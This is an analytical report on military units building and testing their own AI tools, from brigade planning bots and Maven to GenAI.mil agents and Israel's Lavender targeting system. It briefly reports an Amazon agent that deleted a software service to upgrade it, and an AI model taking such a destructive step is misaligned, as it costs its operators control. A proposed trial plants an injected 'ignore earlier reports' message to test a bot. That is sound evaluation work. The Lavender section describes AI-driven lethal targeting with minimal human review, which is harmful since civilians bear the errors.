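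The intelligence bot helped process more than 25,000 spot reports (brief accounts of something a drone has seen), an average of one every 35 seconds, day and night. The staff also used AI to issue a warning order, the battalions' first notice of a mission, less than half an hour after the division's order arrived. For a defensive battle, the brigade finished its full order 72 hours ahead. Brigades at the centre normally publish theirs at about the time Geronimo's scouts set out. The battalions used the extra time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and the defence held.

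The staff used AI to look for weaknesses in plans that people had drawn up. They did not use it to develop courses of action, the alternative plans compared before one is chosen, because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Bell also did not use it to write the commander's intent, which he considers his own responsibility.

*Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), written by three captains on the brigade's staff, describes the same rotation more cautiously. It reports that the warning order took up to an hour, not half an hour, though the two accounts may refer to different orders. Both times are fast, but neither account gives a time for the same staff working without the bots.

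The captains' list of errors is the most useful safety evidence from the rotation. The AI tools got unit names wrong, reversed phase lines (lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate an advance), added control measures that weren't in the original order, and misjudged travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these errors could lead friendly units to fire on each other. Section chiefs caught them, and the captains credited "training and discipline, not luck" for that.

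They may be right, but a list of caught errors doesn't show how many were missed. A staff could estimate that number by having two officers check the same draft separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14 different errors, so both missed about one. If only 4 were the same, the estimated total would be 30, and both would have missed about 12. This method usually underestimates the total because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

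The rotation is also weak evidence that AI can't plan. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* put Bell's verdict in its headline, but the captains write in their Modern War Institute article that the plans officer never asked the AI for courses of action. An Air Force experiment, DASH-3, did compare people with software at this task. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best systems' plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. Those figures compare the best software with typical human performance, and air missions differ from a ground battle that a staff spends a day planning. Still, the result is a good reason for the brigade to test its assumption that AI can't plan.

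The captains warn that their tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified training environment". Geronimo, the opposing force, never found the brigade's command posts, so the staff apparently never had to plan a battle without access to the bots.

The division also builds weapons. It made about 150 of the brigade's 228 one-way attack drones, at around $750 each. It also worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory to add guidance that keeps a drone flying towards its target after it loses contact with the operator. Because the operator selects the target, the drone is probably semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's weapons directive, so it would need realistic tests but no senior review. Bell described live firing with the drones but gave no figures for how often they hit the wrong target.

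### In-house targeting tools in Europe

The Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force in Europe is developing its own software agents to find targets in sensor data and follow them through to an assessment of the strike. Its commander, Col. Jeff Pickler, described the agents at a February 2026 press conference about Dynamic Front 26, an exercise with 23 NATO countries (Wright, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*, 2026). He said processing 1,500 targets a day was "beyond the human scope".

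The figure of 1,500 is a goal for a future war, not a count of what the tools did. Defense Daily's *Army Worked With ‘In-House’ AI Tools At European Exercise* reports that the Army worked with the tools at Dynamic Front, where troops handled thousands of simulated threats and targets daily. But Pickler said some of the systems were "literally still in beta", and Brig. Gen. Steven Carpenter, who commands the Army's long-range fires headquarters in Europe, said Dynamic Front was not one of its experimental exercises, so it is unclear how much of the work the tools did. They should get a fuller trial in 2027, when the command merges Dynamic Front with an experimental exercise. Pickler intends to fully automate many of the processes by then.

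For now, people check the tools' work at several steps. Pickler wants the software to agree with a room of analysts on 90 to 95% of a set of targets. Neither officer gave an error rate, and the Army does not appear to have published one since.

Comparing the tools with analysts who work separately is a good start, provided the analysts don't see the software's answers first. But this measures agreement, not accuracy. If the analysts are right about 84% of targets and the software agrees with them on 95%, the software could be right about anything from 79% to 89%. At 1,500 targets a day, 90 to 95% agreement leaves 75 to 150 daily disagreements. Somebody has to find out which answer was right in each case, because the disagreements could include both the software's worst mistakes and its most useful discoveries.

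A person could still check every target before a strike. At five minutes each, 1,500 checks a day would take 125 hours, or 16 people working eight-hour shifts. Finding and tracking the targets takes far more work, so Pickler's case for automation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that a headquarters has too few people to check the results. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Army Times that, for now, nobody is talking about delegating the decisions themselves to AI (*US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily*, 2026).

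### What Scarlet Dragon tested

The 18th Airborne Corps has the longest record of developing AI through exercises. Its Scarlet Dragon series began in 2020 in the basement of its headquarters and soon began using live weapons. In October 2021, participants searched for targets across 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia and dropped two bombs on a range, according to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021).

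The corps used the series to develop Maven Smart System. At least 21 companies did the technical work, so Maven isn't strictly a unit-built tool, but soldiers largely decided what it should do. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which companies changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and the companies fixed what had gone wrong.

Testing in exercises caught at least one important fault. When the weather changed, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse, and they worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. Soldiers also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Probasco doesn't say how large the drop was. The soldiers probably noticed it because they could look at the images themselves.

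The best-known result is Probasco's report that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even half that saving would be remarkable. But the older cell was fighting a real war with older satellites and networks, and the figure of 20 doesn't seem to include the companies' engineers who worked beside the soldiers. The comparison also measures efficiency, not how often either cell chose the wrong target.

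*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. These figures don't include false alarms, and current image models are probably better.

Even those old figures show that results depend on how people use a tool. Suppose Maven and the analysts make their mistakes independently. If analysts examine every image and use Maven as a second check, both miss an object 6.4% of the time (0.16 × 0.40), so together they find about 94%. If busy analysts look only at what Maven highlights, they find about 50% (0.84 × 0.60), compared with 84% without it. A laboratory test of the algorithm would give 60% in both cases, but an exercise can reveal which way tired staff use it.

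Scarlet Dragon now takes place three times a year. In Scarlet Dragon 26-1, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and unloading it while receiving targeting data through Maven. The Department of War now describes Maven as a system of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

### Where exercises fall short as tests

Exercises are good at revealing faults that people can see without a control group. Bell's brigade tried to have one operator control several drones at once, and it didn't work at the training centre. By May, the brigade had it working with five drones in Montana.

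A comparison helps most with faults that are harder to see. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which 14 students analysed a mission in the usual way while two others did it with agents they had built in Army Vantage. The 14 students took about five hours, or 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, or four person-hours.

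The AI briefing scored 60% "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended heavily on maps and diagrams. It lacked elements such as risk assessments because of gaps in the students' instructions to the agents. A commander who had only the AI version might not have noticed they were missing. The college ran the comparison only once, and the article doesn't describe blind scoring. The human briefing counted as 100% by definition, so the AI couldn't gain points for being right where the students were wrong.

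| | Brigade's bots | European tools | Scarlet Dragon | Staff college trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison group | None reported | Analysts given the same targets, as a goal | A targeting cell from 2003 | 14 students |
| Known correct answers | None reported | Analysts' judgments instead | Practice targets on a range | The human briefing instead |
| Repeated runs | Three full orders in one rotation | None reported | A new cycle every 90 days | One run |
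| Rare events | None reported | None reported | Changes in weather | None reported |
| Evaluator who didn't build the tool | None reported | None reported | A company hired for continuous testing | None reported |

Without these things, units tend to measure what is easy to count. Another Small Wars Journal article presents it as a gain that intelligence and executive summaries grew from no more than three pages to an average of 20. The extra pages may be useful, but somebody has to check them. The staff also fed the AI's summaries back into it, so a mistake in the first day's summary could have been used as source material on the third day.

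*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys and usage rates from four exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college. Students were more likely to use the AI tool outside their own specialities. That is sensible, since experts have less to learn from it, but it means that students used the tool most where they were least able to notice its mistakes.

The choice of evaluator also affects how a result sounds. After DASH-2, an earlier Air Force experiment in the same series as DASH-3, the Department of War reported that the software was as accurate as people and that a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told a conference that the software was about 400 times faster than people but that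 not all its plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's measured tone with the enthusiasm of the official press release.

### A trial that fits into one rotation

A brigade could fill most of these gaps with about 75 hours of work. Bell's brigade already does something similar with its infantry, who carry out each live-fire exercise without digital systems before adding them. An intelligence bot would be the easiest to test, because spot reports are plentiful and the training centre's staff know where the opposing force was.

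1. Twice a day for ten days, someone outside the intelligence section picks a random moment and collects the next 50 spot reports. At the rate Bell described, that takes about half an hour. The 20 batches contain 1,000 reports, or 4% of the total.
2. In ten of the batches, an observer from the training centre adds one unusual report. It might describe an ambulance beside a column of tanks, or contain text telling the bot to ignore earlier reports.
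3. An intelligence officer from another brigade writes ten questions about each batch and works out the answers without the bot. The answers are short, such as a map reference, a time or a number of vehicles. The observer adds what was really there, so that nobody blames the bot for a drone's mistake.
4. Two pairs of analysts each get 30 minutes to answer the questions. One pair uses the bot and the other doesn't, and they swap for the next batch. If one pair is simply better, the swap keeps this from distorting the result.
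5. Everyone enters answers on the same form. Two scorers from outside the brigade mark the forms without knowing who used the bot.
6. The brigade saves the bot's raw output to see how many of its errors the analysts corrected.

The analysts' work would take 40 hours, writing the questions would take about 20, scoring about 10, and preparing the batches about 5. The scorers should log errors by type, because a single error rate would hide the errors that users are unlikely to notice.

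| Type of error | Example | Who would notice it without the trial? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the ambulance | Probably nobody before the strike |
| Invention | It describes a tank platoon that no report mentions | Anyone who looks for the source |
| Wrong place or unit | It puts a friendly company on the wrong side of a phase line | The company, perhaps too late |
| Wrong time | It has a column arriving an hour late | The troops whom the column surprises |
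| Double counting | Three drones see one tank, and it reports three | Probably nobody |

Each method would produce 200 answers. If 20 were wrong without the bot and 10 with it, the brigade would have fairly good evidence that the bot helps. If the bot made no difference and errors were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors within a batch tend to occur together.

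The trial would provide much less evidence about rare events. If the analysts using the bot handled all ten unusual reports correctly, the brigade could claim with 95% confidence only that their error rate on such reports was below about 26%. Six brigades with the same bot and similar analysts would handle 60 unusual reports in total, which would lower that limit to 5% if nobody made a mistake. Brigades pass through the training centre one after another, so the centre could run the trial for all of them and keep the unusual reports secret from the people who build the bots.

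## GenAI.mil and its hundred thousand user-built agents

Users had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by mid-April 2026, and the total has since grown about fivefold. Many of these users work in offices, and their agents mostly draft reports, summarize meetings and work through budgets. These office workers never take part in an exercise, so they can't try out their agents at a training centre as a brigade can.

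### From a pop-up message to an agent builder

On 9 December 2025, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on military computers. A senior Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* said people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked them. The pop-up was genuine and linked to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform, which Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using immediately. By early February, 1.1 million people had used it, and every military service except the Coast Guard had made it its main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

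On 10 March 2026, the Pentagon added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. This Google product lets people build agents by describing what they want. Google suggests using it for tasks such as drafting award submissions and breaking a large project into a checklist (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*).

Suppose an office must tell Congress every year how many military aircraft can't fly for lack of spare parts. An officer with no coding experience could build an agent to draft the report:

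1. The officer types instructions in plain English, such as "Use the same format as last year. Take every number from the attached tables."
2. The officer uploads last year's report, the law that requires it and this year's tables from each air base.
3. The officer writes some standard prompts, such as "Draft the section on engines".
4. The officer adds colleagues who may use the agent.

The Department of War says builders can share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment". Neither its *Launch of Agent Designer* nor Google's announcement mentions a test before that step.

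Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried the builder and described its limits in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. The table is current as of about May 2026.

| An agent could | An agent could not |
| --- | --- |
| Use uploaded files and public sources | Read email, SharePoint or other internal systems |
| Write a news summary every morning | Email the summary to anyone, even its builder |
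| Serve colleagues whom the builder added one by one | Spread through a simple link |
| Produce documents, though this often failed | Produce a spreadsheet to download |
| Follow a conversation within one chat | Remember earlier chats |

Schaeffer considers these limits defects, and for a busy office they are. They also protect against an agent that acts on a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* describes an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a whole software service to upgrade it, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent with the limits in the table couldn't do that. If it makes a mistake, a person has to copy the mistake into an email or report before it can do harm.

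The limits are already loosening. GenAI.mil now has an API, which lets other programs send requests to the models and use the answers, although Schaeffer reports frequent failures. CDAO (2026) announced that a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents would move to GenAI.mil in late June. If a future update lets agents send email, many of them will become more useful, but emails might go out without anyone seeing a draft.

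### How many of the agents people use

By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, users had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense. A session is one person using one agent once. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week.

That comes to about 11 sessions per agent since the launch, and fewer than two per agent per week. The averages for user-built agents may be lower, because the total may include sessions with the Pentagon's ready-made agents. At 180,000 sessions a week, at most 36,000 agents could have had five sessions each, or one per working day. So at least 67,000 agents, or about 65%, had fewer. Use also seems to have slowed since the launch, since 1.1 million sessions in five weeks averages 220,000 a week, more than the current 180,000.

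The Pentagon does not appear to have published the share of agents in regular use. Popularity is usually very uneven, so a rough model can assume that the second most popular agent gets half as many sessions as the first, the third gets a third as many as the first, and so on. In that model, only about 15,000 of the 103,000 agents would get at least one session a week, and about 3,000 would get at least five. The next table shows how much use reviewing the most popular agents would cover, if each review took a full day.

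| Agents reviewed, most used first | Share of sessions covered | Full-time reviewers needed over five weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 43% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 81% | 400 |
| All 103,000 | 100% | 4,120 |

Forty reviewers is a realistic number for a department of this size, and they could test the 1,000 most popular agents fairly thoroughly. But about 69,000 sessions a week would still involve unreviewed agents. Like Joyce's review trigger, a ranking by use would miss important agents that people rarely need, such as the one that drafts the aircraft report for a few weeks a year.

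Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had expected users to build a handful of agents. They built over 40,000 in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. The same page put the total at more than half a million by about November 2026, which implies roughly 14,000 new agents a week since April. Reviewing each new agent for one hour would require about 350 full-time reviewers. No later count of sessions seems to be public, so it is unclear whether use has grown at the same pace.

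The user figures are less consistent. In June, Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). But in September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million had ever used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Michael's figure was therefore probably everyone who had ever used it. In the same week as Mazol's speech, a news report gave a weekly figure higher than his total (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Mazol may have used an old number, since nearly the same one had appeared in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

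### What the official safeguards would catch

Officials cite four safeguards for the agents: a security authorization, operating limits, human review and the CDAO's test team.

The authorization covers controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's cloud security level for sensitive unclassified data, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Every agent inherits the platform's authorization, which should keep outsiders away from the aircraft tables but does not address whether the agent adds them up correctly.

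The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said the authorization came with "clear operational boundaries" but didn't list them. Technical limits, such as the lack of access to email, work even when a user is careless, but written rules work only if people know and follow them. Michael said the policies were clear and that using AI was "not that different" from using a web browser, where people can also search for things the department forbids. The comparison is fair for deliberate misuse but less helpful for mistakes, because a browser shows a page that somebody else wrote, while an agent writes new text that an officer will sign.

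Of the four, only human review could routinely catch a wrong number in a draft. Users are supposed to check an agent's output before they submit it, and the Department of War says the platform reminds them to. Review works well when the reviewer knows the subject and has the source documents open, but a colleague who borrows the agent may not know the subject or have the documents.

Robert Malpass, the CDAO's deputy for intelligence, praised the office's testers for working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work that includes AI. He was describing efforts to develop methods, and he did not give any results or say how many agents had been tested. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for GenAI.mil or any agent on it.

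### A report to Congress in five hours

Officials often cite writing reports to Congress as an example of what the platform can do. Michael said AI could help cut the time needed to produce one from 200 hours to five. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told a conference about a team that had lost staff and used GenAI.mil to write its report. The team called it "the best report we've written in the past five years", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The time savings could be large, since Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, according to a GAO figure cited in Rogelberg's (2026) *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

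The story is weak evidence of accuracy, though. The team judged its own work, and Glassman didn't name the report, so outsiders can't check it. A short-staffed team gains the most from AI but has the fewest people to check what the AI wrote.

In the aircraft example, suppose the bases' tables add up to 430 grounded aircraft, but the draft gives 410, a number the agent found in a news article about last year's report. The officer would probably not notice, because 410 looks reasonable. The platform's web search could cause an error like this. A defence official told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that the platform drew on web content by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy", and that most users wouldn't know to switch it off. The CDAO, however, said that grounding answers in Google Search greatly reduces hallucinations. Both could be right, because web search helps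 with public facts but can supply a plausible wrong number when the correct one is only in an uploaded file.

If the report contains 300 figures and three are wrong, an officer who checks 30 at random has a 73% chance of missing all three. Checking every figure at two minutes each would take ten hours, twice as long as Michael allows for the whole job. With the full check included, the office would still spend only 15 hours instead of 200, so it has ample time for it.

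Sharing the agent could cause a leak. Suppose the officer adds twelve people from other offices who write similar reports. The published report gives only national totals, but the uploaded tables show which squadrons are short of which parts. Many products of this kind let anyone who can use a shared agent ask about its files. If this platform does too, all twelve could get the full list of shortages. The platform's authorization wouldn't prevent this, because all twelve have legitimate accounts. Adding people by name at least makes the officer think about each one, but the officer may not know who is allowed to see readiness data. A quick test is to have one of the twelve ask the agent for every base's figures before the rest get access.

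A new model could also change the report. The Pentagon added two newer Gemini models in late April 2026 (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether existing agents switch to new models automatically. An agent that drafts an annual report could go through several models between reports. Suppose one base leaves a cell blank because it hasn't finished counting. The old model wrote "not reported", but the new one treats the blank as zero, so the national total comes out too low.

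The office can guard against this by keeping last year's tables and the report its staff checked. Before each new report, the agent drafts last year's again from those tables, and the officer compares the numbers with those in the checked report. This takes an hour or two and requires no knowledge of AI, but it won't reveal mistakes on kinds of data that last year's tables didn't contain.

### Complaints about training and guidance

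The CDAO offered free training from the day the platform opened, but a week later users told DefenseScoop they had received no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until the Pentagon explained "in what specific workflows" people should use it. Other users worried about who could see their prompts and whether companies would train models on them.

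Some users were happier. An infantry corporal used the platform to write procedures for his company, and it covered points he hadn't considered, but he warned that people must check its facts. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, although they lacked the military's own terms.

Users' hardest questions were about when not to use AI. They asked whether it should fill in the risk assessment for a rifle range, and who would be to blame if it made a mistake and somebody got hurt. Agents make these questions more urgent, because a builder who misjudges what AI should do can pass that error on to everyone who uses the agent.

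About 26,000 people had completed training around the time Agent Designer launched, or about 2% of the 1.2 million users, according to Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*. By June, 50,000 had signed up for it and there was a waiting list, which suggests that a lack of places was at least part of the reason so few had been trained.

*Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported on 7 December 2026, a year after the launch, that the department was still creating "very basic" but required training. A basic course for everyone is sensible, but people who build agents for others need to know more, such as how to choose test cases and when to repeat them. Agent Designer could require a short lesson on this before a user shares an agent for the first time.

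### Nichols's case for commanding agents

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the verb in the Pentagon's slogan should be "command" rather than "use", because agents are subordinates rather than tools. The model is mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

As a hobby, Nichols runs dozens of agents on a rack of computers in a Maryland basement. They search for underpriced AI hardware, even when Nichols is unreachable. Nichols wants the department to organize its agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that units control. Because nobody can hold an agent accountable, the human commander must take responsibility for every risk.

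The part about qualification is the most useful for unit-built tools. Nichols cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to how it will do a particular job, and a unit should test its agent on the work it will do. Six tests are too few, because six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%.

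Running agents on models that units control would solve one problem in the aircraft example, because the model would change only when the unit chose. But each unit would have to maintain its own computers and fix its own security flaws, and units with different models could share less test evidence.

The comparison with command has limits. A commander who takes responsibility for a platoon has usually watched it train for months, but an officer can take responsibility for fifty agents in an afternoon without knowing how often any of them fails. Nichols's hobby also has low stakes, since a mistake means a bad purchase. And an agent that can only draft text, like those Schaeffer tested, needs someone to check its drafts more than it needs a commander.

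### The argument for speed

Officials think slowness is the greater danger. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, called AI a "race" and said the military could no longer take five to ten years to adopt something new. Malpass said he was on "team 'Go Fast'". In September, Stanley said "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong answer to demands to slow AI development.

Mapes is right that a ten-year process makes no sense for software that a supplier may replace in months, but his argument is much weaker against a short test. Checking whether an agent copies figures correctly might take a day, and the office could keep using its old method in the meantime. Michael defended the platform more specifically in June, saying that it served "the average employee" and not the troops of Central Command. That is a good reason not to review most agents, since a task like writing a job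 description doesn't need a safety review.

### New models and classified networks

On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil. An official called this "wartime speed" in Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, although it came almost nine months after officials first said the tools were coming. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that months of security testing preceded ChatGPT's approval.

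ChatGPT comes with its own agent builder, called custom GPTs. An officer who finds that ChatGPT writes better can move the aircraft agent there by copying the instructions and files, but should then repeat all the tests. A department-wide list of agents would now have to cover more than one builder.

Officials had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude. A dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products. In late August, a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal. A unit can thus lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the model's quality, so it should keep its instructions, files and tests outside the platform.

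Michael said at the launch of Agent Designer that agents would start on unclassified networks and "then we'll get to classified and top secret", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Google amended its contract in April to allow classified work. In September, Mazol said the department would put the leading models on its secret and top secret networks and in special access programmes, its most restricted projects. It is unclear whether Agent Designer had reached any of these networks or programmes by early December.

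The move would weaken Michael's point about the average employee. He said in June that experts draw up target lists "independent of AI" but that AI could help choose when to strike, using data on the weather and the location of friendly forces. A staff officer on a secret network might build an agent to do that. If the agent got a friendly unit's position wrong, soldiers could be killed, and fewer people would have the clearance to check its work.

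In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent by Senator Warren's office in July, lawmakers complained that the department had told Congress and the public little about its use of these tools.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public audit of the agents on GenAI.mil, no confirmed case of harm caused by one, and no published department-wide rule written specifically for them. GAO's October audit covered some AI agents but relied on survey answers. The lack of known incidents is only slightly reassuring, because a wrong number in a report to Congress would look like a clerical error unless somebody recorded that an agent had drafted the report.

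*All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a CDAO task force that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne improve their workflows. The task force could also test agents when it visits units. Stanley said in September that the department was rethinking how it brings agents into its work. He was mainly worried about a shortage of computing power and wanted to use models of the right size for each job. Smaller models would save money, and many agents would probably work just as well on them, but builders would have to retest their agents to find out.

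## An Israeli intelligence unit's targeting tool

Lavender, a tool reportedly built by the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. A mistake could lead the air force to bomb the wrong family's home, whereas most agents on GenAI.mil draft text that somebody can still correct.

Abraham (2024) revealed the tool in *‘Lavender’*, published on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described the tool, and all had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage adds little independent confirmation.

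Unit 8200 has far more expertise than a sergeant with an Army Vantage account. All Israel News describes the unit's innovation centre, "The Studio", where soldiers and reservists, some of them employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta, develop AI. Lavender is only partly a unit-built tool, because a data science team trained it and officers in targeting rooms used it. But military personnel apparently built, tested and approved it for their own use, and none of the officers mentioned an outside tester.

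### From phone records to a list of names

*‘Lavender’*, the AI Incident Database's archived copy of most of Abraham's report, contains the officers' description of how the tool worked. The military collected data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people through mass surveillance. It trained Lavender on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, to learn which characteristics they shared. Lavender then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by Unit 8200's commander doesn't name Lavender, but it suggests that such characteristics might include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

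Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn ratings into a list of potential targets. If the threshold is 80, a man rated 81 is listed and a man rated 79 is not, although the evidence about them is almost the same. "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described this step in a 2023 lecture on a tool of this kind.

B., a senior officer, said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days without targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. This is the largest number of people marked at one time, not the number attacked. He said the size of the list depended on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative.

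The demand for more targets came from the prime minister, according to an Israeli newspaper account cited by Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. When the chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours, the prime minister asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by the 35th day, or about 430 a day. That total covers targets of all kinds, so the number that came from Lavender can't be worked out from it.

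### The sample and the 20-second check

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then authorized its sweeping use. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it.

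They still had to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, reviewed dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike also needed an assessment of how many civilians it might kill.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking the target's sex would not catch these mistakes, though it would catch one where the militant had given his phone to his wife. Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and many of them were men too.

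Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about 15 days for 100 analysts working 12 hours a day. That is a heavy load in wartime, but probably not impossible for an army that had just mobilized its reservists.

Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another thought only senior commanders were worth an officer's time. B.'s argument is serious, because an angry or exhausted analyst might well be wrong more than 10% of the time, though nobody seems to have published an error rate for analysts working without Lavender. But even with the same error rate, a slower process would have put far fewer people on the list by mistake, because it would have produced far fewer names.

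### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. The IDF told the Guardian in a statement that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which gives analysts up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organizations. The IDF said it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

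A longer account by the IDF (2024), first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure its rules require:

1. Analysts use Lavender to connect information that other analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorized. Staff regularly update the database and verify its data.
2. A trained and authorized analyst decides whether a person meets the legal definition of a target, which means belonging to an organized armed group or taking a direct part in hostilities. The analyst must examine the intelligence independently and can't rely on Lavender alone.
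3. An authorized intelligence officer approves the identification.
4. An operational commander, who is not one of the people who identified the target, decides whether to strike after considering operational, policy, humanitarian and legal advice.
5. For each strike, the military weighs the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians and takes feasible precautions. It may not approve strikes by category.

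The IDF says it needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians, which leaves analysts with a vast amount of material to review. It argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

Analysts who followed this procedure would have caught many of the mistakes that the officers describe. Both accounts could be partly true, since the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. But they disagree on whether the IDF had a tool that predicts who is a militant. The 2023 lecture, given before the war, supports the officers on this point. In it, a Unit 8200 commander described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks the results.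 Like the IDF, he stressed that people make the final decisions.

Neither IDF document gives an error rate, a minimum time for examining a name or the share of names that analysts rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful because, if about 10% of the names were wrong, analysts who examined each one independently should have rejected roughly one in ten. An investigator with access to the military's records could probably work out the rate quickly.

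### Which claims rest on anonymous officers

| Claim | Evidence for it | IDF's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender exists and helps analysts identify militants | The officers and the IDF | Agrees, but calls it a database |
| It rates people from 1 to 100 | Unnamed officers; the 2023 lecture describes a similar tool | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that a kill list existed |
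| A sample of several hundred showed 90% accuracy | Unnamed officers | Gives no accuracy figure |
| An officer spent 20 seconds on a name | One unnamed officer, about his own work | Requires an independent examination |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two unnamed officers, who gave different numbers | Says it assesses each strike individually |

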